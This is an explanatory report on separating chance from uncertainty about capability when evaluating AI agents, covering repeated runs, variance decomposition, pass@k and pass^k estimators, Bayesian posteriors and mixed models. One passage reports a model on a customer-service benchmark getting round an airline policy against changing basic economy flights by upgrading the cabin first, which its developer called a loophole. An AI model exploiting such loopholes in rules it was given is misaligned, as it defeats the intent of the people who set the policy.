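# Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty in the Evaluation of AI Agents

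## Two kinds of uncertainty in testing an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. Developers and outside evaluators test agents by giving them tasks and checking the results, but an agent often passes a task on one attempt and fails it on the next. Two kinds of uncertainty make these results harder to interpret. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance and remains no matter how much an evaluator knows about a fixed agent, task and test setup. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge and could be reduced with more or better evidence.

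Suppose an agent is asked to book a suitable flight from Boston to Denver for under $400. An evaluator makes ten runs, each a complete attempt at the task. A grader (the test, rule, person or model that decides whether a run succeeded) passes six of the ten.

Three explanations fit this result. The agent may succeed only some of the time, perhaps because it sometimes misreads a fare. Ten runs may be too few to show how often it succeeds, and the true rate could be well above or below 60%. Or the agent may have booked an acceptable flight all ten times, but the grader accepted only the one flight it had on file. These explanations call for different remedies, since more runs, for example, will not fix a bad grader.

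Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "trial" for what this report calls a run. It also distinguishes what an agent reports from what it has done. A flight-booking agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. An agent consists of a model and its surrounding software, so changing either one makes it a different agent for the purposes of a test.

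### Chance in a run and the precision of an estimate

The success probability, p, is the long-run share of runs in which a fixed agent succeeds at a given task. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, define p as the expected value of a score r(x, y), where x is the task and y is the path the agent follows. The score is 1 if the grader passes the result and 0 if not. The expected value is the average score over all the paths the agent might follow, weighted by their probabilities. For a fixed task, agent and grader, p is a fixed but usually unknown number, even though the outcome can vary from run to run.

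The variance of a single outcome is p(1−p). The evaluator estimates p by dividing the number of successes by the number of runs, N. If the runs are independent, the number of successes has variance Np(1−p). Dividing the count by N divides its variance by N², so the variance of the estimate is p(1−p)/N. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the quantity it estimates. For an agent with p = 0.6, the figures are as follows.

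| Runs (N) | Variance of one outcome, p(1−p) | Variance of the estimate, p(1−p)/N | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.024 | 0.155 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.0024 | 0.049 |
| 1,000 | 0.24 | 0.00024 | 0.015 |

Testing reduces the variance of the estimated success rate, which reflects what the evaluator has yet to learn, but not the variance of a single outcome. After a thousand runs, the evaluator knows the agent's success probability to within a percentage point or two but still cannot say whether the next booking will succeed. That remaining uncertainty is aleatory. Capability uncertainty is the evaluator's epistemic uncertainty about how often an agent succeeds, or could succeed, at a kind of task. It is large after six passes in ten runs. The 95% Wilson confidence interval runs from about 0.31 to 0.83, and an agent with a success probability of one half would pass six or more runs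 out of ten about 38% of the time.

"The agent is unreliable" and "ten runs are too few" can both be true. Ten runs are too few because chance affects the outcome of each one. If the agent's probability of success, p, were exactly 0 or 1, the variance p(1−p) would be zero and every run would end the same way.

Some agents come close to this on some tasks. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 desktop tasks. The agent earned full credit every time on 42 tasks, never earned it on six, and varied on the other two. Results varied much more for a mid-range model in *AgentLens* (2026), a study of coding agents. Over five runs, it always passed 15 of 32 test scenarios, always failed one, and varied on the other 16. Even five passes in five runs are only weak evidence that an agent always succeeds, since an agent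 with p = 0.9 will pass all five 59% of the time.

### When several outcomes are valid

Now suppose that eleven flights satisfy the request and the grader has a single reference, meaning that its only standard of correctness is one stored answer or one set of tests built around one solution. The agent books a valid flight on every run, but which one it books depends on the order in which it reads the search results. It books the stored flight in six runs out of ten, so it scores 60%, the same score an agent that fails at random might get.

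Let v be the probability that the agent books a valid flight, and s the probability that a valid booking is the stored one. The pass rate estimates v × s, so a result of 0.6 could come from v = 0.6 and s = 1, from v = 1 and s = 0.6, or from values in between, such as v = 0.8 and s = 0.75. A thousand runs would give a precise estimate of the product, but they still would not show which of these values of v is correct.

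Having many valid outcomes is a property of the task, not a form of randomness. The agent's choice among them may well vary by chance, but the traveller gets a suitable flight either way, and the variation looks like failure only because the test accepts a single reference answer. An agent that always booked the same valid but unlisted flight would score zero out of ten with no randomness. Anthropic advises evaluators that a 0% pass rate over many runs of a frontier model most often means the task is broken. The uncertainty is still epistemic, because the evaluator lacks knowledge, but reducing it takes a different kind of evidence. Someone has to check the rejected bookings against the request, or score the agent against all acceptable outcomes or a spread of expert judgements.

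On τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had to apply an airline policy that barred changes to basic economy flights. The model noticed that passengers could change cabin class and that other classes allowed flight changes, so it upgraded customers first and then moved their flights. The grading rubric required a refusal, so the model lost marks. Anthropic's guide describes one such solution as better for the user. In the model's system card, quoted in Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.5*, the company calls the same kind of move a loophole and reports that the behavior disappeared when testers stated explicitly that the policy was meant to prevent modifications by any route. An airline might reasonably agree with the rubric. More runs can't settle the disagreement, because it is about what counts as success.

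### Where variation enters

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, normally drawing each from a probability distribution. In a long task, an early difference between runs can change everything after it. On one task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, runs of the same model scored from 0.000 to 0.679 out of 1, even though the testers reset the software to the same state before each run.

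Evaluators can remove most of this variation by setting the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks tokens, to zero, so that it takes the most probable token at each step. Some variation remains even then. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) draws on 60,000 runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of real software problems. Benchmark scores based on a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run, and their standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0. Computing hardware is a likely contributor. Processors round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and the order may depend on how busy the machine is. When two tokens are nearly tied, that difference is enough to change which one the model picks. The 1.5-point figure does not separate this effect from others, such as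 differences in how tools respond.

Tools and simulated users add variation from outside the model. A flight search can time out, and the "traveller" is often a second language model, which may phrase the request differently each time or get its own budget wrong. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines the records of individual runs on the flight-booking part of τ-Bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues concluded that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had made the measured rate at which frontier agents pass five runs out of five nearly 50% too low. A simulated user's mistakes are aleatory if the evaluator holds the setup fixed, but repairing the simulated user would remove many of them.

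The choice of tasks also affects an agent's score. An agent that books a simple return flight 60% of the time may manage a three-city trip much less often, so the same agent will score lower on a benchmark with more of the harder trips. Milletarì and Kundu point out that even if we knew the exact success probability on every tested task, we would still be uncertain about untested tasks. This uncertainty can be large. In the leaderboard data of *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), lasting differences between models account for less of the variation in scores than the combined effects of the software around the model and the tendency of particular models to do well on particular benchmarks and tasks. Evaluators need repeated runs on many tasks to separate differences between tasks from chance within a task.

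The grader is the last source of uncertainty. A model used as the grader can give different verdicts on the same booking. A coded rule gives consistent verdicts but may reject valid variations. Kirgis and colleagues add that the correct answer can change, as when a fare rises above the limit after the test was written. Noise from the grader need not be the main source of variance, though. In the *AgentLens* repeats, 60.5% of the variance in the overall quality score came from whether the agent reached a formally verified end state, and much less came from the judges' scores.

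### The evaluator's uncertainty and the agent's confidence

An agent can also be uncertain, or at least report that it is, and research on "uncertainty in agents" is often about this. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a flight-booking agent. Partway through a conversation, the agent has to decide whether to complete the reservation or ask another question about dates, budget or layovers. A good internal estimate of its chance of error would help it choose.

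The evaluator's uncertainty is about the agent's success probability, and it can be large or small however sure the agent is. The agent might declare itself 95% sure on every one of ten runs and pass six, which gives the evaluator only a rough estimate of that probability. With 10,000 runs, an evaluator would know a success probability of 0.6 to within about half a percentage point, while the agent might have no idea on any given run whether it had booked the right flight.

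An evaluator also cannot replace testing by asking the agent how confident it is. Oh and colleagues checked how well two models' stated confidence predicted success on τ²-bench tasks. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen successful run had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. GPT-4.1 scored 0.575 on retail tasks and 0.685 on telecom tasks, and Kimi-K2.5 scored 0.523 and 0.580. Newer models may do better, but evaluators would still need graded runs to establish that the models' confidence deserved trust. Decisions about whether an agent is good enough to release therefore rest on the evaluator's uncertainty, with the agent's confidence as one possible piece of evidence.

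### Origin of the terms

"Aleatory" comes from the Latin *alea*, a dice game, and "epistemic" from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge. The distinction is nearly as old as the mathematics of probability. Fox and Ulkumen (2011), in *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty*, trace the aleatory idea to Pascal and Fermat's work on dividing the stakes of an unfinished game of chance. The epistemic idea appears in Pascal's wager on the existence of God, which concerns a fact that either holds or does not. English speakers tend to say there is "a 90% chance" of a random event but that they are "90% sure" of a fact. According to Ian Hacking's history, which Daston (2007) reviews in *The History of Emergences*, the word "probability" has covered both meanings since about 1660. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed numbering the two meanings, but hardly anyone adopted his proposal.

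Engineers adopted the distinction to analyse the risk of rare failures, especially at nuclear plants. In 1997, the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) defined both kinds of uncertainty in its *Recommendations for PSHA* (probabilistic seismic hazard analysis). The committee gave the example of an imagined record of earthquakes at a site going back thousands of years, which would remove nearly all the epistemic uncertainty but still leave the strongest shaking in the coming year to chance. It acknowledged that the border between the two kinds was somewhat arbitrary. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) base the label on whether the modeller sees a way to reduce the uncertainty.

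Equipment tests at nuclear plants more closely resemble agent tests because they also consist of repeated passes and failures. *Uncertainty and Uncertainties*, a lecture from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, classes uncertainty about how many times a relief valve will work before it fails as aleatory, and uncertainty about the valve's true failure rate as epistemic. Its industry data include 3 failures in 713 trials for one type of valve and 214 in 75,452 for emergency diesel generators. By the formula above, the failure probability is 0.42% with a standard error of 0.24 points for the valves, and 0.28% with a standard error of 0.02 points for the generators. The generators' failure rate is known much more precisely because there are more trials, though the extra trials don't make any one generator more likely to start.

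The difference affects what a decision-maker should do next. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) uses the example of a detector that gives false alarms. If nobody knows the false-alarm rate, it may be worth studying the detector before acting on it. If the rate is well known and too high, the main remedy is a more reliable or independent detector. Likewise, once an evaluator knows that the flight-booking agent succeeds 60% of the time, more runs of the same test will not make it succeed more often. The developer has to improve the agent or give it a way to catch and retry its failures.

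## How repeated runs separate chance from uncertainty about capability

A benchmark's headline score is an average over many tasks, so both chance in the runs and the choice of tasks affect it. Milletarì and Kundu derive a formula for how much each contributes. An evaluator can use it to work out whether more runs or more tasks would help.

### The variance of a benchmark score

Suppose a benchmark has M tasks and the agent attempts each one N times. The agent succeeds on task i with probability ρᵢ. Across the population of tasks that the benchmark represents, these probabilities have mean μ and variance τ². The evaluator wants to know μ, the chance that one run succeeds on a randomly chosen task, and estimates it with the mean score over all runs.

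1. Take a single task. The share of its N runs that succeed has expected value ρᵢ and variance ρᵢ(1−ρᵢ)/N, as in the flight-booking example.
2. Average over the M tasks, holding their success probabilities fixed. The expected score is the average of the ρᵢ. Runs on different tasks are independent, so the variance of the score is the sum of the M task variances divided by M².
3. Let the tasks vary too, as M independent draws from the population. By the law of total variance, the overall variance is the average of the step 2 variance plus the variance of the step 2 expected score. Averaging the step 2 variance over the population gives E[ρ(1−ρ)]/(NM). The expected score is an average of M independent draws, each with variance τ², so its variance is τ²/M.

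Adding the two parts gives

Var(mean score) = τ²/M + E[ρ(1−ρ)]/(NM)

The quantity E[ρ(1−ρ)] is the variance of a single run on a fixed task, averaged over tasks. It measures chance, and its contribution to the error shrinks with more runs or more tasks. The quantity τ² measures how much the agent's success probability differs from task to task, and its contribution shrinks only with more tasks.

τ² is a real difference between tasks and has nothing to do with ignorance. The ignorance is in τ²/M, which reflects how few tasks the evaluator has tried. Likewise, ρ(1−ρ) is aleatory, while E[ρ(1−ρ)]/(NM) measures how far luck in past runs may have pushed the score from the truth. Both terms of the formula are thus epistemic uncertainty about μ.

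Milletarì and Kundu give an example in which the agent succeeds with probability 0.2 on 75% of tasks and 0.8 on the other 25%. Its mean success rate is μ = 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35, and the variance between tasks is τ² = 0.75 × 0.15² + 0.25 × 0.45² = 0.0675. Both kinds of task have a run variance of 0.16, so E[ρ(1−ρ)] = 0.16. The table shows the standard error for several ways of testing this agent.

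| Tasks (M) | Runs per task (N) | Total runs | Standard error for the task population | Standard error for these tasks alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.048 | 0.040 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.029 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.026 | 0.004 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.015 | 0.013 |

A thousand runs spread over a thousand tasks give about half the standard error of a thousand runs on a hundred tasks. With a hundred tasks, the standard error cannot fall below 0.026, however many runs are made. The last column is for an evaluator who cares only about the tasks in the benchmark, perhaps because they are the agent's whole job. The τ²/M term then disappears, and only the total number of runs matters.

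The formula assumes that the benchmark's tasks are a random sample from the population of interest. Benchmark designers usually choose tasks by hand, often because they are difficult or because they are easy to grade. Milletarì and Kundu warn that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

### Why one run per task hides the split

Many benchmark scores come from a single run on each task. The outcome of one run on a randomly chosen task has variance τ² + E[ρ(1−ρ)]. Since τ² = E[ρ²] − μ² and E[ρ(1−ρ)] = μ − E[ρ²], the sum is always μ(1−μ), so it depends only on the average score. The following three agents all have μ = 0.35.

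| Success probabilities | τ² | E[ρ(1−ρ)] | Variance of one run | Chance that two runs on a task both pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 on every task | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.2275 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 on 75% of tasks, 0.8 on 25% | 0.0675 | 0.16 | 0.2275 | 0.19 |
| 0 on 65% of tasks, 1 on 35% | 0.2275 | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.35 |

With one run per task, each agent passes about 35% of the tasks, so even a million tasks would not distinguish the agents, but a second run on each task would. Two runs on the same task share its success probability, so the covariance of their outcomes across the benchmark is τ². For the agent in the middle row, the chance that both runs pass is 0.19, and subtracting μ² = 0.1225 gives τ² = 0.0675.

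An evaluator with one run per task can still calculate a valid standard error for μ, since that requires only μ(1−μ)/M, but can't tell whether the agent fails by chance or consistently fails particular tasks. This matters to a developer because retries could improve the agent in the top row but would do nothing for the agent in the bottom row, which needs a fix for particular tasks.

A few runs per task are enough to separate the two kinds of variance, but they exaggerate the differences between tasks. Even if every task had the same success probability, the observed pass rates would differ by chance. Their variance is τ² + E[ρ(1−ρ)]/N, which for the agent in the middle row is 0.1475 with two runs per task, more than twice the true τ². Testing more tasks does not remove the excess, because it depends on the number of runs per task. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) recommends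 estimating the run variance and subtracting its contribution.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured the split on real agents with 64 runs per question. They report the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance that lies between tasks, or τ² divided by τ² + E[ρ(1−ρ)]. It is 0.30 for the agent in the middle row. On the hardest level of GAIA, a set of questions that require tools and several steps of reasoning, they found 0.304 for OpenAI's GPT-4o with web search and 0.629 for GPT-5. Both models are now old, but the figures show how widely the split can vary. The GPT-4o estimate was 0.428 after two runs per question and fell steadily with more runs. Their formula does not subtract the run noise, which biases the estimate upward by enough to explain the fall.

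Mustahsan and colleagues treat a low intraclass correlation as a sign of an inconsistent agent, but note that it can also mean the tasks are too alike. An agent that succeeded 99% of the time on every task would be very consistent, yet its intraclass correlation would be zero. On FRAMES, a benchmark of questions that draw on several documents, GPT-5 with search scored higher than GPT-4o with search (77% against 64%) but had a lower correlation (0.496 against 0.735). By their figures, the variance within questions was somewhat higher for GPT-5 (about 0.089 against 0.063), and the variance between questions was only half as large (0.088 against 0.174). Reporting the two variances separately shows whether a low correlation reflects inconsistency or similar tasks. Run-to-run variation can account for most of the variance in scores. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues,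 2026) attributes about 54% of the variance on four scientific tasks to repeating the same configuration.

### Counting runs as if they were tasks

A common mistake is to pool all the runs and treat each one as separate evidence about the task population. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 runs on each of 20 tasks, with the tasks' success probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The mean score was 0.4825 whether or not the runs were pooled, but their formula gave a standard error of 0.073, while treating the 400 runs as independent gave 0.025. A 95% interval would be about 0.34 to 0.63 with the correct standard error and 0.43 to 0.53 with the pooled one.

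The discrepancy grows with more runs. At 100 runs per task, the pooled standard error would be about 0.011, but with 20 tasks this varied, the actual standard error would typically be at least 0.065. The pooled figure is also wrong for an evaluator interested only in those 20 tasks. Pooling counts differences between tasks as chance, so it overstates the standard error from chance in the runs alone, which was 0.020 with the original number of runs.

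Even Mustahsan and colleagues, who derive the same two-part variance as Milletarì and Kundu, make this mistake elsewhere in their paper, where they recommend a confidence interval formula that divides by the total number of runs.

### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

When two agents attempt the same tasks, differences in task difficulty partly cancel out of the gap between their scores. If a new version of an agent is 5 percentage points more likely to succeed on every task, only chance in the runs makes the measured gap uncertain. In general, the variance of the difference between scores A and B is Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B), and the covariance is large when the same tasks are hard for both agents.

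Wang compared many pairs of language models and found that chance in the runs usually contributed more to the uncertainty about the gap between them than the choice of questions did. In one comparison on SWE-Bench-Verified, between two models trained from the same starting point, the choice of problems contributed about a sixth as much to the standard error as chance did. The gap between these models was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per problem, and 3.5 after Wang averaged the results over five successive training checkpoints. Repeated runs therefore help much more when comparing two similar agents than when estimating how well one agent would do on new tasks.

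### Succeeding at least once and succeeding every time

Agents with the same average score can be very different to use. Two measures capture the difference. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent runs on a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. For a task with success probability ρ, these are 1 − (1−ρ)^k and ρ^k. A benchmark's figure is the average over its tasks. For the three agents above, with k = 5, they are:

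| Success probabilities | Pass@1 | Pass@5 | Pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 on every task | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.005 |
| 0.2 on 75% of tasks, 0.8 on 25% | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.082 |
| 0 on 65% of tasks, 1 on 35% | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Pass@k suits a user who can check the results and keep a good one, such as a programmer with a reliable set of tests. Pass^k suits a business that needs the agent to handle the same kind of request correctly every time. It is also better when a failure is costly, such as buying a non-refundable ticket to the wrong city. Pass^k has to be calculated for each task and then averaged across tasks. Raising the overall score of 0.35 to the fifth power instead gives 0.005, which is far too low for the agent in the middle row.

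With C successes in N runs on a task, the unbiased estimators are

pass@k ≈ 1 − (N−C choose k)/(N choose k)

pass^k ≈ (C choose k)/(N choose k)

where "N choose k" is the number of ways to pick k runs out of N. The estimators look at every possible group of k runs and count the share with at least one success or with only successes. The flight-booking agent passed six runs out of ten. There are 120 ways to pick three of those runs, of which four contain only failures and 20 only successes. Its estimated pass@3 is therefore 116/120, or 0.97, and its estimated pass^3 is 20/120, or 0.17.

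Raising the observed pass rate to the power k, which here gives 0.6³ = 0.216, overestimates pass^k on average, because lucky results raise the cube more than unlucky ones lower it. For an agent whose true success probability is 0.6, such estimates from ten runs average 0.26, against a true pass^3 of 0.216. The unbiased estimator avoids this but requires at least k runs, and it can be imprecise. Its standard error in this case is 0.18 by Milletarì and Kundu's variance formula, nearly as large as pass^3 itself.

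Milletarì and Kundu used the measures to study how reinforcement learning affected an agent built on Qwen-3.8-27b, an open-weight model. Their test, Thinkingbox, covers five business settings with about 100 tasks each. The average pass rate was higher after training in every setting, by between 4 points (retail) and 15 points (banking support). Pass^k also rose, but the change in pass@5 was not statistically significant and pass@20 stayed almost the same. The training seems to have made the agent more consistent at tasks it could already sometimes do, without enabling it to do many new ones. Even in banking support, where the average gain was largest, the observed pass rate fell on 28 tasks and rose on 69.

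### A posterior for one task

Estimates from few runs can look too certain. An agent that passes ten runs out of ten has an observed pass rate of 1, and putting that into ρ(1−ρ)/N gives a standard error of zero. Bayesian methods avoid this by representing the evaluator's knowledge of ρ as a probability distribution. The evaluator starts with a prior and updates it with the results to get a posterior.

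If all values of ρ from 0 to 1 are equally likely before the runs, then after C successes in N runs the posterior is a Beta(C+1, N−C+1) distribution, whose density is proportional to ρ^C × (1−ρ)^(N−C). For six passes in ten, the posterior is Beta(7, 5). Its mean is 0.58, and its middle 95% runs from 0.31 to 0.83, about the same as the Wilson interval. It also gives a 73% chance that the agent succeeds more often than it fails. For ten passes in ten, the posterior is Beta(11, 1), which gives a 5% chance that ρ is below 0.76.

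The posterior also separates uncertainty about the next run into chance and the evaluator's ignorance about ρ. After six passes in ten runs, the outcome of the next run has variance 0.243. Chance accounts for 0.224, the expected value of ρ(1−ρ), and ignorance accounts for 0.019, the variance of the posterior. After 600 passes in 1,000 runs, chance accounts for 0.2398 and ignorance for 0.0002. The benchmark formula uses the same arithmetic, but its τ² measures actual differences between tasks rather than the evaluator's uncertainty about one task.

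The prior strongly affects the estimate when there are few runs. Suppose the evaluator knows that this task comes from the population in which 75% of tasks have ρ = 0.2 and 25% have ρ = 0.8. Six passes in ten runs are 16 times as likely on the easier kind of task, so the probability that this task is the easier kind rises from 25% to 84%. The expected success probability is then 0.71, compared with 0.58 under the flat prior.

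In practice, evaluators can estimate a prior from the results on all the tasks. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) fits a mixture of Beta distributions to the success counts and uses it to calculate pass@k and pass^k for values of k larger than the number of runs. The paper tests the method on mathematics and science questions with 80 recorded runs each. When estimating pass^60 from only ten of those runs, the method had an average error of 4.9 points, against 12.0 for the shortcut. The unbiased estimators did better once there were at least k runs. The method also doesn't make up for a shortage of tasks, as its 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide on a 30-question mathematics test with five runs per question.

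Bayesian methods can also rank models, which is the aim of *Don't Pass@k* (2025), by Mohsen Hariri and colleagues. Rankings by pass@k or single-run accuracy are often unstable on benchmarks with only tens of problems, according to the paper.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidance on these questions, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026). It distinguishes two things that a score may estimate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance on all the questions that could have been in it. In the notation above, benchmark accuracy is the average of the ρᵢ and generalized accuracy is μ. Only generalized accuracy has the τ²/M term in its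 variance, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In that case, one model is better on these questions, but it isn't clear from the evidence which would be better on others like them.

Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, which are standard in many other fields. In a simple version, the log-odds of success, log(ρ/(1−ρ)), equal the AI model's ability minus the question's difficulty. If ability exceeds difficulty by 1, for instance, the success probability is 73%. The difficulties are "random effects", drawn from a common distribution whose spread the analyst estimates from the data. Because all the AI models answer the same questions, each one's results help to estimate the difficulties.

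The approach was tested on 22 frontier language models and three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, compares methods on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The methods gave similar estimates of accuracy but confidence intervals of different widths. The usual method, which divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions, gave intervals much too wide for benchmark accuracy. It was valid for generalized accuracy, though less precise than methods using several runs per question. Mixed models gave the narrowest intervals.

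The extra precision depends on stronger assumptions, such as the shape of the distribution of difficulties. Keller and colleagues found that simulated data supported the method when the statistical model was well specified, and mixed models offer some ways to check the assumptions on real data. The estimated difficulties can also expose problems with a benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, the estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels.

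The models also separate variance within questions from variance between them. A group of language models averaged about 83% on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tests. "Penguins in a Table" asks about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies" asks whether arguments are valid. The language models answered each question more consistently in "Penguins in a Table" than in "Formal Fallacies", but their accuracy varied more from question to question. The identity given earlier means that the two variances for a model that scores 83% must add up to 0.83 × 0.17, or about 0.14, so if one is larger the other is smaller. These benchmarks only test answers to questions, and the balance may be different for agents that act over many steps.

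### When runs are not independent

All these formulas assume that runs on a task are independent once its success probability is fixed. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, Buran and Čadek tested a related assumption on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, a benchmark for tool-using agents. In their first model, ability and difficulty determine the success probability, p, and the number of successes follows the binomial distribution, as it would for independent runs. Their second model lets the counts vary more than the binomial allows (overdispersion), and it fitted the data much better on both benchmarks. The ranking of agents hardly changed, with a correlation of at least 0.995, but standard methods substantially understated the uncertainty.

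Their model replaces the binomial with a beta-binomial distribution, which has one extra parameter, κ. The variance of the pass rate over N runs becomes

p(1−p)/N × [1 + (N−1)/(κ+1)]

The smaller κ is, the more alike the runs on a task are. Suppose p = 0.6 and κ = 9. Ten runs then give a standard error of 0.21, compared with 0.155 if the runs were independent. As N grows, the standard error approaches 0.155, so even an unlimited number of these runs would estimate p no more precisely than ten independent runs.

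*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) reports overdispersion in a third set of data, in which ten language models searched repeatedly for 95 known security flaws. Buran and Čadek also co-wrote this paper, and all its authors worked for or were affiliated with the security company AISLE, so it is not independent confirmation.

Overdispersion has two possible explanations. Runs on the same task may affect one another or share a disturbance, such as a website outage. Or the runs may be independent, but an agent may be unusually good or bad at particular tasks for reasons that a single ability score and difficulty score cannot capture. Both produce the same beta-binomial counts, so the better fit of that distribution does not show which explanation is right. Tironi and colleagues use it to model differences between tasks, with independent runs on each task.

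If agents have particular strengths and weaknesses, Milletarì and Kundu's formula still holds, because it allows any set of success probabilities. If runs on a task share a disturbance, a standard error based on the spread of task averages is still valid for the task population, provided the disturbances differ from task to task. But the evaluator will mistake some chance variation for real differences between tasks and be too confident about benchmark accuracy. A disturbance that affects every task, like a slow server on the day of the test, is worse, because no comparison between tasks will reveal it. Evaluators can look for shared disturbances by spreading each task's runs over several days and checking whether runs from the same day agree more often than runs from different days.

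## Whether the division into two kinds holds up

The formulas for repeated runs treat chance and ignorance as separate quantities. Critics in engineering and machine learning doubt that anyone can separate them cleanly. Their objections apply most strongly to methods that try to split the uncertainty in a single prediction. The objections are weaker when an evaluator can run the same task many times, but the evaluator still has to decide what counts as the same task, and that decision changes how much of the uncertainty is classed as chance and how much as ignorance.

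### A border that depends on the model

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen propose calling an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if not. Two competent analysts could therefore label the same uncertainty differently without either being wrong.

*Treatment of Uncertainty*, by a US National Research Council panel that reviewed SSHAC's recommendations, compares two models of earthquakes in a region. In one, earthquakes strike at random. The other represents individual faults, each with an unknown location and state of stress. Because geologists know so little about the faults, both models give about the same average hazard and total uncertainty, but much more of that uncertainty is epistemic in the fault model. *Transfer of aleatory to epistemic uncertainty within earthquake ground motion prediction* (Douglas, 2017) illustrates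 the same shift from aleatory to epistemic uncertainty as methods of predicting ground motion become more sophisticated.

Evaluators face a similar choice when they model the agent that succeeds with probability 0.2 on 75% of tasks and 0.8 on the rest. If they use one success probability for the whole benchmark, the entire variance of a run, 0.2275, counts as chance. Using a separate probability for each task reduces the variance attributed to chance to 0.16.

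The panel also doubted that the label should affect decisions. A rational person should bet the same way on a coin before the flip, when the uncertainty is all aleatory, and after the flip but before anyone looks, when it is all epistemic.

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen point out that ignorance can make random events dependent on one another, which matters when there are several. Suppose a travel company gives an agent five bookings and expects half of them to succeed. If the company knows that the success probability is 0.5, the chance of five failures is 3%. If it thinks the probability is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, each booking still has a 50% chance of failing, but the chance of five failures is 16%, because the same unknown probability applies to all five. A company that treated its ignorance as chance would badly underestimate the risk of a run of failures.

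### Definitions that conflict

Machine-learning researchers have tried to replace the modeller's judgement with formulas. The position paper *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) lists seven schools of thought about what aleatory and epistemic uncertainty mean and argues that some of them contradict each other even in a toy example.

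In the example, a learner (a model in training) has to predict a yes-or-no outcome that is "yes" with unknown probability θ. The data it has seen rule out every value except θ = 0 and θ = 1, so the outcome is either always "no" or always "yes", but the data don't indicate which.

One common definition measures epistemic uncertainty by how much the remaining hypotheses disagree. It uses entropy, a measure of unpredictability that is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome:

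epistemic = entropy of the overall prediction − average entropy under each hypothesis

If the two hypotheses are equally likely, the overall prediction is 50–50, with an entropy of 1 bit. The outcome is certain under either hypothesis alone, so the average entropy is 0. The epistemic uncertainty is the difference, 1 bit, which is the most a yes-or-no outcome allows.

Another school, which Kirchhof and colleagues trace to Wimmer and colleagues, holds that epistemic uncertainty should shrink as the learner rules out hypotheses. On this view, epistemic uncertainty must be close to zero here, because only two values of θ remain out of infinitely many. It would be highest if every θ from 0 to 1 were equally likely, but the entropy formula gives only 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty in that case.

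The term "aleatoric" has a similar problem. If someone fits a straight line to curved data, some error will remain even with unlimited data. Some researchers call that error aleatoric because no straight line can remove it, and others object that a curve could. *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) shows that when common methods ignore this kind of bias, they overstate aleatoric uncertainty and understate epistemic uncertainty.

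Kirchhof and colleagues think that conversation makes the division harder to maintain. Suppose someone asks a chatbot when the first Harry Potter film came out but doesn't name a country. The chatbot can reduce its uncertainty by asking which country the user means, although the uncertainty looks irreducible if the only remedy considered is more training. Once the chatbot stops asking and answers, any remaining uncertainty is irreducible again, at least until it asks another question. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen had made the same argument about engineering models, in which aleatory uncertainty "transforms" into epistemic uncertainty.

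These are good reasons to distrust any single number presented as an agent's epistemic uncertainty. They are less directly relevant to the evaluator's uncertainty about how often the agent succeeds. The follow-up question still matters to the evaluator, because an agent may be more likely to succeed if it can ask the traveller about dates and layovers. The success probability has no definite value until the evaluator decides, as part of the test setup, whether the agent may ask.

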